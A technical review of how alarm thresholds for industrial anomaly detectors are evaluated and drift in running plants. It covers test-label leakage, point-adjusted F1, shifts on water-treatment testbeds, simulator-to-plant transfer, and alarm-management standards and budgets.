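Cools and colleagues also compared thresholds tuned on test labels with thresholds set only from normal training images, at the 97.5th percentile of a smoothed curve fitted to the scores. Dinomaly, a leading detector, had an F1 of 0.99 with the first threshold and 0.87 with the second. With the second, it still caught every defect, but it misclassified 21% of the images, practically all of them good parts it rejected. The F1 of Cools and colleagues' modified version of Dinomaly fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

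Hindsight explains only part of Dinomaly's 12-point drop. Cools and colleagues found that its scores on training images were systematically lower than on new normal images, so a threshold set from the training scores was bound to be too low. The smaller drop for their own detector suggests that a better rule for setting the threshold would recover some of the gap. They also found visible defects in test images labelled "good", including a cracked hazelnut shell and a zipper with misaligned teeth, so a threshold tuned on those labels scores higher if it lets these defects through.

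Test labels can inflate a detector's score before anyone sets a threshold. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examined 12 detectors that search for unusual graphs (networks of linked nodes). It reports that using test labels to choose which saved version of a model to keep raised the score by 8.1 points on average, compared with choosing on normal validation data. For two of the detectors, choosing with randomly shuffled labels could produce gains just as large, so their improvement may have come entirely from the selection process.

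In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, trace part of the habit to the datasets, which usually have no validation set. Researchers therefore stop training when the test score peaks, or report the best test score of the run. VAD, a dataset from a real production line, includes 1,000 defective training images, so the engineers could hold back a tenth of the training data and use it to decide when to stop. This raised the area under the ROC curve on the test set for all three detectors, from 68.4% to 82.5% in the largest case. A validation set is therefore worth having if the plant has enough real faults to fill one.

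High scores on laboratory images carried over badly to the production line. The best detectors exceed 99.9% on MVTec AD, but among eight detectors trained without real defects, the highest area on VAD was 88.0%. Two others that also learned from VAD's 1,000 defective images scored only slightly higher, at 88.6% and 89.0%. Baitieva and colleagues also found that if the threshold let through 2% of the bad parts, the detector that reached 88.0% would pass only 16.5% of the good ones. Inspectors would have to recheck the other 83.5%.

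They then changed the images without changing the products. Artificial noise, blur, shadows and shifts of colour and perspective cut the area by 17 to 42 points, depending on the detector. In photographs of aircraft-engine blades, real changes of lighting, background and camera angle cut it by 1.6 to 17.1 points. The artificial changes may be harsher than most factories would see, but a validation score computed on images from the original set-up doesn't reflect the effect of either kind.

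### Point adjustment

Some published F1 scores are high because of how researchers count hits. Under point adjustment, a whole fault interval counts as found if the detector flags a single sample in it. The idea is sensible in origin, since an operator needs only one alarm per fault, even if the fault lasts 900 seconds. Lyu traces the method to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, and it became the default in time-series research.

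The extra hits also count toward precision. Garg and colleagues gave each sample in the WADI test data a random score and chose the threshold with the best adjusted F1. That threshold flagged 0.17% of samples, or about 290 over two days. Without adjustment, about 17 of those flags would be correct by chance. But a random detector with this flag rate has a 78% chance of hitting a fifteen-minute fault at least once, and adjustment then counts all 900 samples as detected. A few lucky hits therefore become thousands of true positives, compared with about 280 false positives.

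| Dataset and detector | Ordinary F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, random scores | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| WADI, best real detector overall | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| SWaT, random scores | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| SWaT, best real detector overall | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

On both testbeds, the random detector matched or beat the real one under point adjustment, while raising about 140 false alarms a day on WADI. Garg and colleagues proposed the composite F1 in the last column to correct this. It measures recall by event and precision by sample, so a single chance alarm can count as detecting a fault but does not offset hundreds of false alarms.

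*Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review, advises against using point-adjusted F1 at all. One of the replacements it recommends is VUS-ROC, a version of the area under the ROC curve that tolerates small timing errors. Lyu's tests cast doubt on that choice. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to a real detector on any of the replacement measures. When the best of 41 runs was kept, they came close on 60% of recordings under VUS-ROC, but on only 8% under the precision-based version, VUS-PR. Lyu recommends precision-based measures and asks researchers to state how many runs they tried. Precision-based measures are also safer for an engineer reading a published score, because papers rarely report how many runs were discarded.

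### What a sound score establishes

A validation score is a fair estimate of performance on similar data if nobody used the same data to choose the threshold, the detector or when to stop training. This means tuning on one set of events and scoring on another, with all samples from the same event in the same set. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the missed-fault rate because normal data are plentiful, though checking that it meets a very low limit takes a lot of normal data.

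The number of independent faults in the validation data limits how precisely the missed-fault rate can be estimated. A detector must catch 29 out of 29 faults before we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%. For 5%, it must catch 59 out of 59. A plant with one fault a month would need almost two and a half years to record 29 faults, and few plants have that many on record.

Splitting by time gives a more realistic estimate than splitting at random, because the later data include whatever has changed since training. Kgolobe and colleagues held back the most recent normal cycles at SAFARI-1. For one central assembly, D5, the model's average error rose from 0.069 on the training cycles to 0.095 on the last four, close to the threshold of 0.109. Four cycles are too few to tell a trend from chance, but a random split would have mixed old and new cycles and probably hidden the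 rise.

The score also covers only the types of fault in the validation set. An engineer can test how much this matters by repeating the experiment on the floor tiles with one type of fault left out when tuning the threshold, then counting how many faults of that type the threshold catches. If it catches few, the original score is weak evidence of how well the threshold will catch new types of fault.

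## What changes in a running plant, and how far off does the threshold end up?

A validation score reflects how the plant ran when the validation data was recorded. Afterwards, operators change the load, suppliers deliver a different feed and technicians replace sensors, but the threshold stays the same. A change in the base rate alone, worked through earlier, alters precision but doesn't change how the scores of normal and faulty samples are distributed. Other changes do shift the scores, because normal operation changes, new faults differ from the labelled ones, or something alters the readings before they reach the detector.

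### Normal operation shifts

Cooling water is warmer in August than in January, crude oil from a new field boils over a different temperature range, and a recalibrated flow meter may read 2% higher than it did last week. None of these changes is a fault, but a detector that learned normal operation before the change will often give the new readings a higher anomaly score.

Normal operation changed within days in the water testbeds SWaT and WADI. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) compared normal operation in the training recordings with normal operation in the test recordings. SWaT has a standby pump, P102, that starts only when the main pump stops unexpectedly. Its recorded state stayed the same through the seven training days, then took a second value, also normal, during the four test days. A model that has no record of the pump running will treat its start as an anomaly,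 even when the control system has switched pumps as designed.

An analyser in the same plant, AIT201, read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre during training and between 168 and 267 during the test. The lowest test reading was 83 units below the training minimum, a gap about four times the width of the training range. In WADI, one flow meter ranged from 0 to 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training and from 0 to 3.3 in the test.

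Abdelaty and colleagues mention studies that handled such shifts by leaving out the affected sensors or adjusting the detection settings. For instance, in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) chose their input sensors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Leaving out a sensor that drifts takes little effort, but the detector can't then detect a fault that shows only on that sensor. Abdelaty and colleagues argue that adjusting the settings isn't enough either, and that the model of normal operation has to be updated too.

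Some shifts are planned, as when a plant moves between operating regimes such as full load, part load and start-up. A detector trained in one regime may flag normal operation in another. The usual Tennessee Eastman data don't test for this. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* that the data cover a single operating point, whereas real plants change load and product grade.

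### New faults differ from the labelled ones

Labelled faults are mostly the ones that people could stage or happened to record. In the floor-tile experiment described earlier, a threshold tuned without two kinds of damage missed nearly all the damage of those kinds. That is an extreme case, but large differences in how well a detector picks up different faults are common. Shi and colleagues scored 50 separate attack intervals on the HAI testbed with a single detector and computed the area under the ROC curve for each interval against the same pool of normal samples. The median was 0.95, but the lowest was 0.25, which means that samples from that attack usually scored lower than normal ones. An engineer whose validation set contained only the easy attacks would have expected far better detection than the plant would get.

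Real faults also tend to be gentler than staged ones. Hartung and colleagues worked with a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, where clogging and similar faults built up over 10 to 60 minutes. Early in such a fault, the readings stay within their normal range. As the fault grows, the control system hides part of the change. If a heating surface clogs, the controller supplies more heat to hold the temperature, so the temperature looks normal and the fault shows only in the heating power. A detector that scores mainly the controlled temperatures and pressures will pick up such a fault late, if at all.

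### Something alters the readings on the way

A detector gets its readings through transmitters, network links and usually a historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements. Abdelaty and colleagues list firmware updates, new device settings and noise on the communication channels among the causes of shifted data. A historian could also start to store ten-minute averages, which would remove short spikes from normal and faulty data alike. If an engineer shortens the interval between decisions from 30 seconds to 10, the same 1% false-alarm rate produces 86 false alarms a day instead of 29.

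When a link fails, a system may also keep repeating the last value it received. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested how stuck readings affect a detector that scores how fast the sensor readings are changing. A working sensor always has some noise, so a stuck one changes less than normal. On data from a real plant with some sensors stuck at a fixed value, this detector's area under the ROC curve was about 0.44, which is worse than chance. A detector based on principal component analysis, a standard method that learns how sensors normally vary together, reached 1.00 on the same data because it also responds to the level of a reading.

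Engineers also change the detector itself. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable part to GDN, a neural network that predicts each sensor from related ones, and cut its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. When they refitted the scoring rule to the improved model, as an engineer normally would, normal samples scored higher in some of the five test recordings. In one, the 99th percentile of those scores rose from 171 to between 1,511 and 2,017, depending on the training run. The share of attack samples detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 50%, but it rose to 72% when they kept the old scoring rule. An engineer who updates a model therefore has to recheck the scoring rule and the threshold, even if the new model predicts normal operation better.

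### What a shift does to the alarm count

In the running example, normal scores follow N(0,1), scores during a fault follow N(3,1), and tuning for F1 on a validation set with 12% faults gave a threshold of 2.06. In the table, that threshold and the 30-second schedule stay the same, and only the scores change.

| Change in the plant | Mean normal score | Mean faulty score | False alarms in a fault-free day | Detection rate |
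|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 57 | 83% |
| Normal scores rise by one unit | 1 | 3 | 416 | 83% |
| All scores rise by one unit | 1 | 4 | 416 | 97% |
| Normal scores scatter 50% more widely | 0 | 3 | 244 | 83% |
| New faults are milder | 0 | 2 | 57 | 48% |
| All scores fall by one unit | −1 | 2 | 3 | 48% |

A shift of one unit is one standard deviation of the normal scores. If the detector watched only the level sensor described at the start, whose residuals scatter by 4 mm, a replacement sensor that reads 4 mm too high would cause a shift of that size. Even a quarter-unit rise in the normal scores increases false alarms from 57 to 101 a day.

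The same upward shift in normal scores multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is stricter. The threshold of 3.35, which had the best F1 at one faulty sample in 1,000, gives 1.2 false alarms a day. If the normal scores rise by one unit, it gives 27, about 23 times as many. At the threshold of 2.06, the same rise multiplies false alarms by about seven. The difference arises because the tail of a bell curve falls by a larger factor per unit further out.

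Even a short shift can cause a large share of the false alarms. If the plant spends a tenth of its time in an operating regime where normal scores are one unit higher, it averages 93 false alarms a day, and 45% of them occur during that tenth.

The bottom row shows the dangerous change, in which all scores fall by one unit, as they might after somebody smooths the data. False alarms drop from 57 a day to 3, but the detector misses more than half of the faulty samples. At one faulty sample in 1,000, precision rises from 4% to 30% and F1 from 0.08 to 0.37, so a supervisor who counts alarms, or checks what share of them are real, would conclude that the detector had improved. The typical normal score also drops from 0 to −1, but nobody looks at scores that raise no alarm unless they have arranged to.

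Milder faults are even harder to notice, because they change neither the number of false alarms nor the scores of normal data. The only evidence is a fault that somebody discovers by other means.

The table also shows which shifts a new threshold can correct. If all scores rise by one unit, moving the threshold to 3.06 restores both the 57 false alarms and the 83% detection rate. If only the normal scores rise, the same move restores the 57 false alarms but cuts detection to 48%, because normal and fault scores now overlap more. The area under the ROC curve stays at 0.983 in the first case and falls to 0.921 in the second, so an unchanged area doesn't show whether the old threshold still works.

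### Old thresholds on new recordings

Shi and colleagues, whose formulas for the alarm chain opened the discussion, measured the effect on real recordings in August 2026. They took five published detectors and ran each on SWaT, WADI and HAI, which gave fifteen detector–dataset pairs. For every pair they computed the same score, half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals:

$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_t - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (r_t - \mu_0)$$

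Here $r_t$ is the vector of residuals at time $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the residuals in normal training data. Shi and colleagues call $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ the reference. With $p$ residuals and an accurate reference, the average score in normal operation is $p/2$.

They then set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data, which should flag about 1% of normal samples. On the SWaT test data, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal samples, or about 2,300 false alarms a day each on the 30-second schedule. The fifth, GeCo, which derives its process model automatically from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. The plant and the test days were the same for all five, so the size of the shift depends on how a detector turns readings into residuals.

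Shi and colleagues don't identify the physical cause, but the standby pump suggests one way such numbers can arise. If a reading hardly varied in training, its residuals have a tiny variance, and the score divides by that variance. A residual that normally scatters by 0.001 and then moves by 1 adds half a million to the score. GDN's typical score on the WADI test recording was 78 million times the expected $p/2$.

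The four noisy detectors flagged 93% to 95% of the attack samples, but almost any detector that flagged 80% of the normal samples would do the same. Three of them still ranked attack samples above normal ones fairly well, with areas under the curve between 0.81 and 0.85, so their scores contained useful information that the threshold did not use.

The error on HAI was smaller and would be harder to notice. Shi and colleagues set thresholds at the 99.5th percentile of normal development data, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or about 14 false alarms a day. They tried two scores on the same GDN residuals. The simpler score, modelled on GDN's own, had a false-alarm rate of 0.51% but detected only 38% of attack samples. The Mahalanobis-based score detected 72% and had a higher area under the curve (0.89 against 0.84), but its false-alarm rate was 2.19%, or 63 a day, about four times the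 nominal rate.

The HAI recordings also differ from one another. The 99th percentile of the normal scores was 81 in one of the five recordings and 171 in another, so a threshold that was right for the first would have been far too low for the second. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the first two recordings and applied it to the other three. The rate there was 0.27%, after they excluded normal samples that closely followed an attack. That is about 8 false alarms a day instead of the 29 allowed, so a lower threshold would have stayed within the limit and caught more attacks.

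### Letting the threshold move

One remedy is to recalculate the threshold from recent data. Shi and colleagues tried setting it at the 99th percentile of the scores from a trailing 12-hour window. They also tried updating the reference every hour from the residuals of the preceding 12 hours, leaving out the most recent hour. A guard paused the updates when more than 20% of the last hour's samples had unusually high scores, for up to 24 updates in a row. The table gives each detector's detection rate on SWaT, followed by its false-alarm rate.

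| Detector | Fixed threshold, fixed reference | Trailing threshold, fixed reference | Trailing threshold, guarded updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 79.6% | 16% / 10.4% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79.2% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78.3% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80.3% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

A trailing threshold was nearly enough for NSIBF. It cut the false-alarm rate from 80% to 3.3%, while the share of attack samples flagged fell from 94% to 71%. Updating the reference as well made both rates worse. FuSAGNet needed the new reference, which gave it 71% detection at a 1.4% false-alarm rate. GDN also improved with the new reference but still missed about two-thirds of the attack samples. TranAD had ranked attacks no better than chance from the start, and neither change fixed this.

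GeCo needed no repair, and the remedies made it much worse. Its detection rate fell from 69% to 16% with a trailing threshold and to 5% with an updated reference. Its false-alarm rate stayed at about 1% throughout, so operators who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the drop in detection.

Much of the damage comes from one attack that lasted about ten hours and supplied about 70% of the attack samples that counted. A few hours into it, a 12-hour window consists largely of attack data, and the trailing threshold and reference adjust to that data as though it were normal. Hourly updates lowered FuSAGNet's area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.71 without the guard and raised it to 0.92 with the guard. The guard made no difference for TranAD and GeCo.

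Shi and colleagues checked this by leaving the long attack out of the scoring but keeping it in the data used for updates. Unguarded updates then raised the area for all four shifted detectors on SWaT, by 0.13 to 0.33. They also replaced each score with its rank among scores from a recent 12-hour window. This cut the area by about 0.2 for GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD when the long attack was included, but barely changed it when the attack was left out.

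The sample-by-sample detection rates probably overstate the harm to an operator, who would have had an alarm in the first hours of a ten-hour attack. But an alarm that clears while the attack continues can lead the next shift to think the trouble is over. Keeping a moving threshold from learning faults is a separate problem.

Updates helped some pairs and hurt others. To decide which pairs to update, Shi and colleagues measured, as a ratio, how far the typical score in a recording had moved from its expected value. They took the median of each hour's scores and then the median across hours, which needs no fault labels. They recommended an update if the ratio was above 10 and none if it was below 3. Seven of the fifteen pairs were above 10, and guarded updates improved four of them, including three WADI detectors whose area rose by 0.20 to 0.34. The other eight all lost accuracy when updated.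 Averaged over the fifteen pairs, the area was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere and 0.809 with updates only for the seven pairs above 10.

Selective updating helps more than updating everything, but the test conditions were favorable. The measure uses the whole recording, attacks included, so an engineer could not compute it during a shift. Shi and colleagues also chose the boundaries of 3 and 10 using three of the fifteen pairs, although the result was similar on the other twelve.

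### From a simulator to a sodium loop

Many detectors are tuned on a simulator and installed in a plant. Blakely's October 2026 study compares 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 measured channels. He used the same kinds of disturbance, meant to represent cyber-attacks, on both. He fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds, and measured the share of disturbed samples each detector flagged.

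Seven of the disturbances could be run on both the simulator and the plant. One replayed earlier readings in place of live ones, and every family of detectors missed almost all of it on both. The table gives the best result in each family for the other six, first on the simulator and then on the plant. The classical family includes principal component analysis. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a forecaster, the dependency detectors model how sensors vary together, and the causal detectors try to learn which readings cause changes in others.

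| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Coordinated changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
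| Noisier sensors | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Sensor drift | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

The detection rates from the simulator did not hold on the plant. The neural family's best detection rate for sensor drift fell from 100% on the simulator to 10% on the plant. Even the classical family, which lost the least, fell from 100% to 6% on a flow oscillation. Comparing the best result from each family somewhat favours the classical family, which has four members here while the others have two each, but that can't explain a fall from 100% to 10% within the neural family.

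The ranking of the detectors partly carried over from one process to the other. At the 0.1% rate, Blakely found a Kendall rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.54 between the two processes, and about 22% of detector pairs swapped places. He describes this correlation as positive but not reliably significant, since it rests on only 10 or 11 detectors. Between two disturbances within one process, the typical correlation was lower, at 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, so the choice of detector depended more on the kind of fault than on the process.

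Blakely read each detection rate off the ROC curve of the test data, at the point where the false-alarm rate was just within 0.1%, so every detector had the right threshold for the data it was tested on. The test period also lay inside the training period. His figures therefore show how much detection a plant gets for a given number of false alarms, but not whether a threshold set in March still gives three false alarms a day in June. The HAI results suggest that it often wouldn't.

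The plant also ran unusually steadily. Of 2,796 labelled stretches of operation, 96.4% were steady, and none was a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects that learned models would do better relative to classical ones in a plant that is often changing between regimes, but his data can't show whether he is right.

### Thirty detectors on a pilot plant

Real chemical-plant data have been scarce because companies keep them private. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. It combines labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF with recordings from laboratory and pilot plants, though the BASF process comes with less detail than the others. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which describes another set of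 real experiments, explains that the Tennessee Eastman data are a poor substitute because they come from a physical model with some noise added, which makes them much better behaved than real measurements.

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on three of the pilot-plant datasets and on the Tennessee Eastman data. The pilot plant has 34 sensors and actuators and takes a reading every 30 seconds. It distilled water, a butanol-water mixture, and a group of chemicals called OMEs. Some of its faults occurred naturally, and the experimenters induced others.

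| Dataset | Share of test samples that are faulty | Mean F1 | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Mean area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| OME | 36% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Tennessee Eastman | not given | 0.86 | 0.91 | – | 0.91 |

The average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the pilot plant. The area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, fell from 0.906 to 0.361. Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to the pilot plant's gradually developing faults, controllers that mask those faults, and sensors 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones.

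The fifth column gives the F1 score from flagging every sample, using the formula $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ given earlier. On the pilot plant's butanol data, this score is higher than the average detector's. Random scores give an area under the precision–recall curve about equal to the base rate, and the average detector fell slightly below the base rate on two of the three datasets. These comparisons are rough, because Hartung and colleagues use versions of both measures that credit overlap between flagged and faulty intervals. They still suggest that the typical detector had learned little that would help an operator.

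The same arithmetic makes the simulator's high scores less impressive. In the Tennessee Eastman test data, a fault lasts through the whole run, so the share of faulty samples is probably high, and a detector that flagged nearly everything would score well. Hartung and colleagues mention an earlier finding that an untrained neural network reached an F1 above 0.93 on this data. Some of the fall from 0.86 to 0.53 therefore reflects an easy test, partly because of the base rate.

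Detector rankings changed a good deal from one dataset to the next. In the supporting tables, a network called LSTM-2S2-P had the best F1 on both the water and the butanol data, but came 28th of 30 on the OME data and 28th on the simulator. The best detector on the simulator also came first on the OME data but 23rd on butanol. An engineer choosing a detector by its simulator score would have picked well for one of the three mixtures. Rankings were more stable in Blakely's study. He suggests this is because he used the same disturbances on both processes, while each of these datasets has its own faults.

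Whether deep learning helps on real data depends on how the methods are compared. Hartung and colleagues conclude that several deep methods beat the classical ones, with an average F1 of 0.62 against 0.56 when they pick the best method of each kind separately for each dataset. But they had 26 deep methods to pick from and only four classical ones, so a deep method was more likely to come out ahead by luck. The best single deep method averaged 0.59 across all three datasets. The classical group had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve. An abstract posted with the supporting tables in February 2026 concludes more modestly that simple techniques such as principal component analysis often do as well as complex ones.

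Hartung and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so their figures can't be converted into alarms per day. They also removed start-ups and shutdowns, and standardised the data within each dataset, which takes out some of the shifts a deployed detector would face. So both real-plant studies leave out the periods when a fixed threshold is most likely to fail.

Shi and colleagues tried their rule for updating the reference on a batch distillation plant from the NoBOOM collection. Each run there is short and the process never settles for long, so they shortened the window from 12 hours to ten minutes. The rule recommended an update for 17 recordings. Results improved on five, got worse on eight and stayed about the same on four.

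## How are limits on false alarms and missed faults agreed?

A plant has to decide how many false alarms and missed faults it will accept before anyone can call a threshold too low or too high. Long before anyone installed a learned detector, process plants had settled much of this for conventional alarms, which sound when a single temperature, pressure or level crosses a fixed limit. Accidents prompted much of that work.

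### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. They overfilled a drum on the line to the flare, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a barrage of alarms during the five hours before the explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even at ten seconds per alarm, they would have needed 23 minutes to handle them all between them.

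The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes from the Milford Haven accident that a site should document the operator's response to each alarm and have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends a critical high-level alarm on drums like the one that overflowed, so the operators there needed far fewer alarms in total and a better one on that drum.

Four years later, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident, and they routinely ignored them.

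### What the standards require

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published the first edition of its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and the fourth in December 2024. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition aligns the guide's terms with the two main standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and IEC 62682 from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current version of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including alarms from separately supplied packages. It therefore applies to a learned detector that raises alarms on the operator's console.

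ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) explains that a company can comply with IEC 62682 but not with EEMUA 191, because EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements. European law separately requires major-hazard sites to cover alarm management in their safety procedures. In Britain, HSE expects these sites to provide evidence that they designed their alarm systems properly and keep them under review, according to Embrey, a human-reliability consultant.

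Under IEC 62682, an alarm alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An alarm is therefore valid only if it has a defined response that the operator can complete in time for it to take effect (Kemble, 2022, *Final element failure alarms*).

Learned detectors have trouble meeting this definition. A high anomaly score means the readings are unusual, but it doesn't show the operator what has failed or what to do. Before connecting the detector to the console, somebody has to write down a response, such as comparing the flow meter with the level in the next vessel and then calling maintenance. If nobody can think of one, the score should go somewhere other than the console. The contents list of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has separate sections for alerts, events and prompts, which it classes as similar functions that are not alarms.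 HSE's *Control systems* suggests logging matters that don't deserve the operator's attention, as long as someone assesses the log soon enough for maintenance staff to act. Signs of a slowly wearing bearing can go in such a log, since an engineer can check the bearing the next morning.

The standards also require a review, called rationalisation, that records the reason for every alarm. According to Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017), the review should record the cause of the alarm, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available. HSE says sites should also document the alarm settings and control changes to them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends a facilitated team drawn from several disciplines, with feedback from the operators. An engineer who had tuned a threshold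 for F1 could tell the team little beyond the fact that 2.06 scored best on the validation data.

*Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) reproduces the example alarm rates in ISA-18.2. An average of about six alarms an hour per operator console, measured over at least 30 days, is very likely to be acceptable, and an average of about 12 is the most an operator can manage. The lower rate is one alarm every ten minutes. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator is expected to need about that long to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process respond.

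An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven hours a month. In its last 11 minutes, Milford Haven was at 25 times the flood rate. The Energy Institute compares EEMUA's recommendations with measurements from working plants, which are now at least 15 years old:

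| Measure | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Standing alarms (on continuously) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The targets suit large process plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them.

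### From an alarm budget to a false-alarm rate

The operator's capacity of 144 alarms a day covers true and false alarms from every source on the console. In the running example, the threshold tuned for F1 gave 57 false alarms a day, so this one detector would use 40% of that capacity. The threshold tuned for G-mean gave 192, more than the operator can handle.

A site can instead start from an alarm budget and work back to the rate. If a detector may raise $B$ false alarms a day and makes $N$ decisions a day, its false-alarm rate must be at most

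$$A = \frac{B}{N}$$

At one decision every 30 seconds, $N$ is 2,880, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 3 false alarms a day. At one decision a second, $N$ is 86,400, and the same rate gives about 86. The table does the reverse calculation, converting a false-alarm budget into a rate.

| Budget for one detector | Rate at one decision per 30 seconds | Rate at one decision per second |
|---|---|---|
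| 3 a day | 0.1% | 0.0035% |
| 1 a day | 0.035% | 0.0012% |
| 1 a week | 0.005% | 0.00017% |
| 1 a month | 0.0012% | 0.00004% |

Most sites use more than one detector. Suppose a plant has 50, one for each large pump and compressor, and its operators agree to one false alarm a week from each. Together the detectors raise about seven false alarms a day, or 5% of the 144 a day. If each detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%, which is 200 times lower than the 1% that Shi and colleagues aimed for on SWaT.

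The priority of these alarms also matters. Under the standards, about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that operators take the high ones seriously. At 144 alarms a day, that allows about seven high-priority ones. If the site gave all 50 detectors high priority, their false alarms alone would fill that quota.

Relying on an average of seven a day also means assuming that the detectors raise false alarms independently, which they probably won't. ABB lists changes of product and process rate among the common causes of nuisance alarms, and such a change can raise the scores of many detectors at once. If 15 of the 50 sounded within ten minutes of a start-up, the operator would face an alarm flood at one of the busiest moments of the week, even though the weekly total stayed within budget. The agreement therefore needs a limit on the peak as well as the average.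 The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets.

Before agreeing to a new setting, a team can work out how it would have changed the number of alarms over the past month or year, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for conventional alarms. The team can do this just as easily with a detector by running it over last year's data, counting the alarms on each shift and showing the operators the worst week.

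### Counting events instead of samples

The conversion from budget to rate counts every flagged sample as a separate alarm, but flagged samples usually arrive in runs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on the 30-second schedule, the operator gets roughly three alarms a day if flagged samples come singly, but one five-minute alarm every three and a half days if they come in runs of ten.

A score that hovers around the threshold has the opposite effect. The alarm repeatedly switches on and off, which operators call chattering. At one petrochemical plant in the Energy Institute's briefing, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week, about once every 11 minutes. The usual fixes are a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved well clear of the limit, and a short delay before the alarm sounds.

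A budget should therefore count alarm events, and the people who agree on it have to define an event. One workable rule is to treat flagged samples less than 30 minutes apart as a single event. A long gap can hide false alarms, since a detector whose flags merge over 24 hours can never exceed one false alarm a day, however many samples it flags. Counting each time the alarm sounds on the console is harder to manipulate.

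Counting samples distorts the missed-fault rate even more, because long faults contain most of the faulty samples. On the SWaT recordings, a detector that found only the ten-hour attack would have a detection rate of about 70%.

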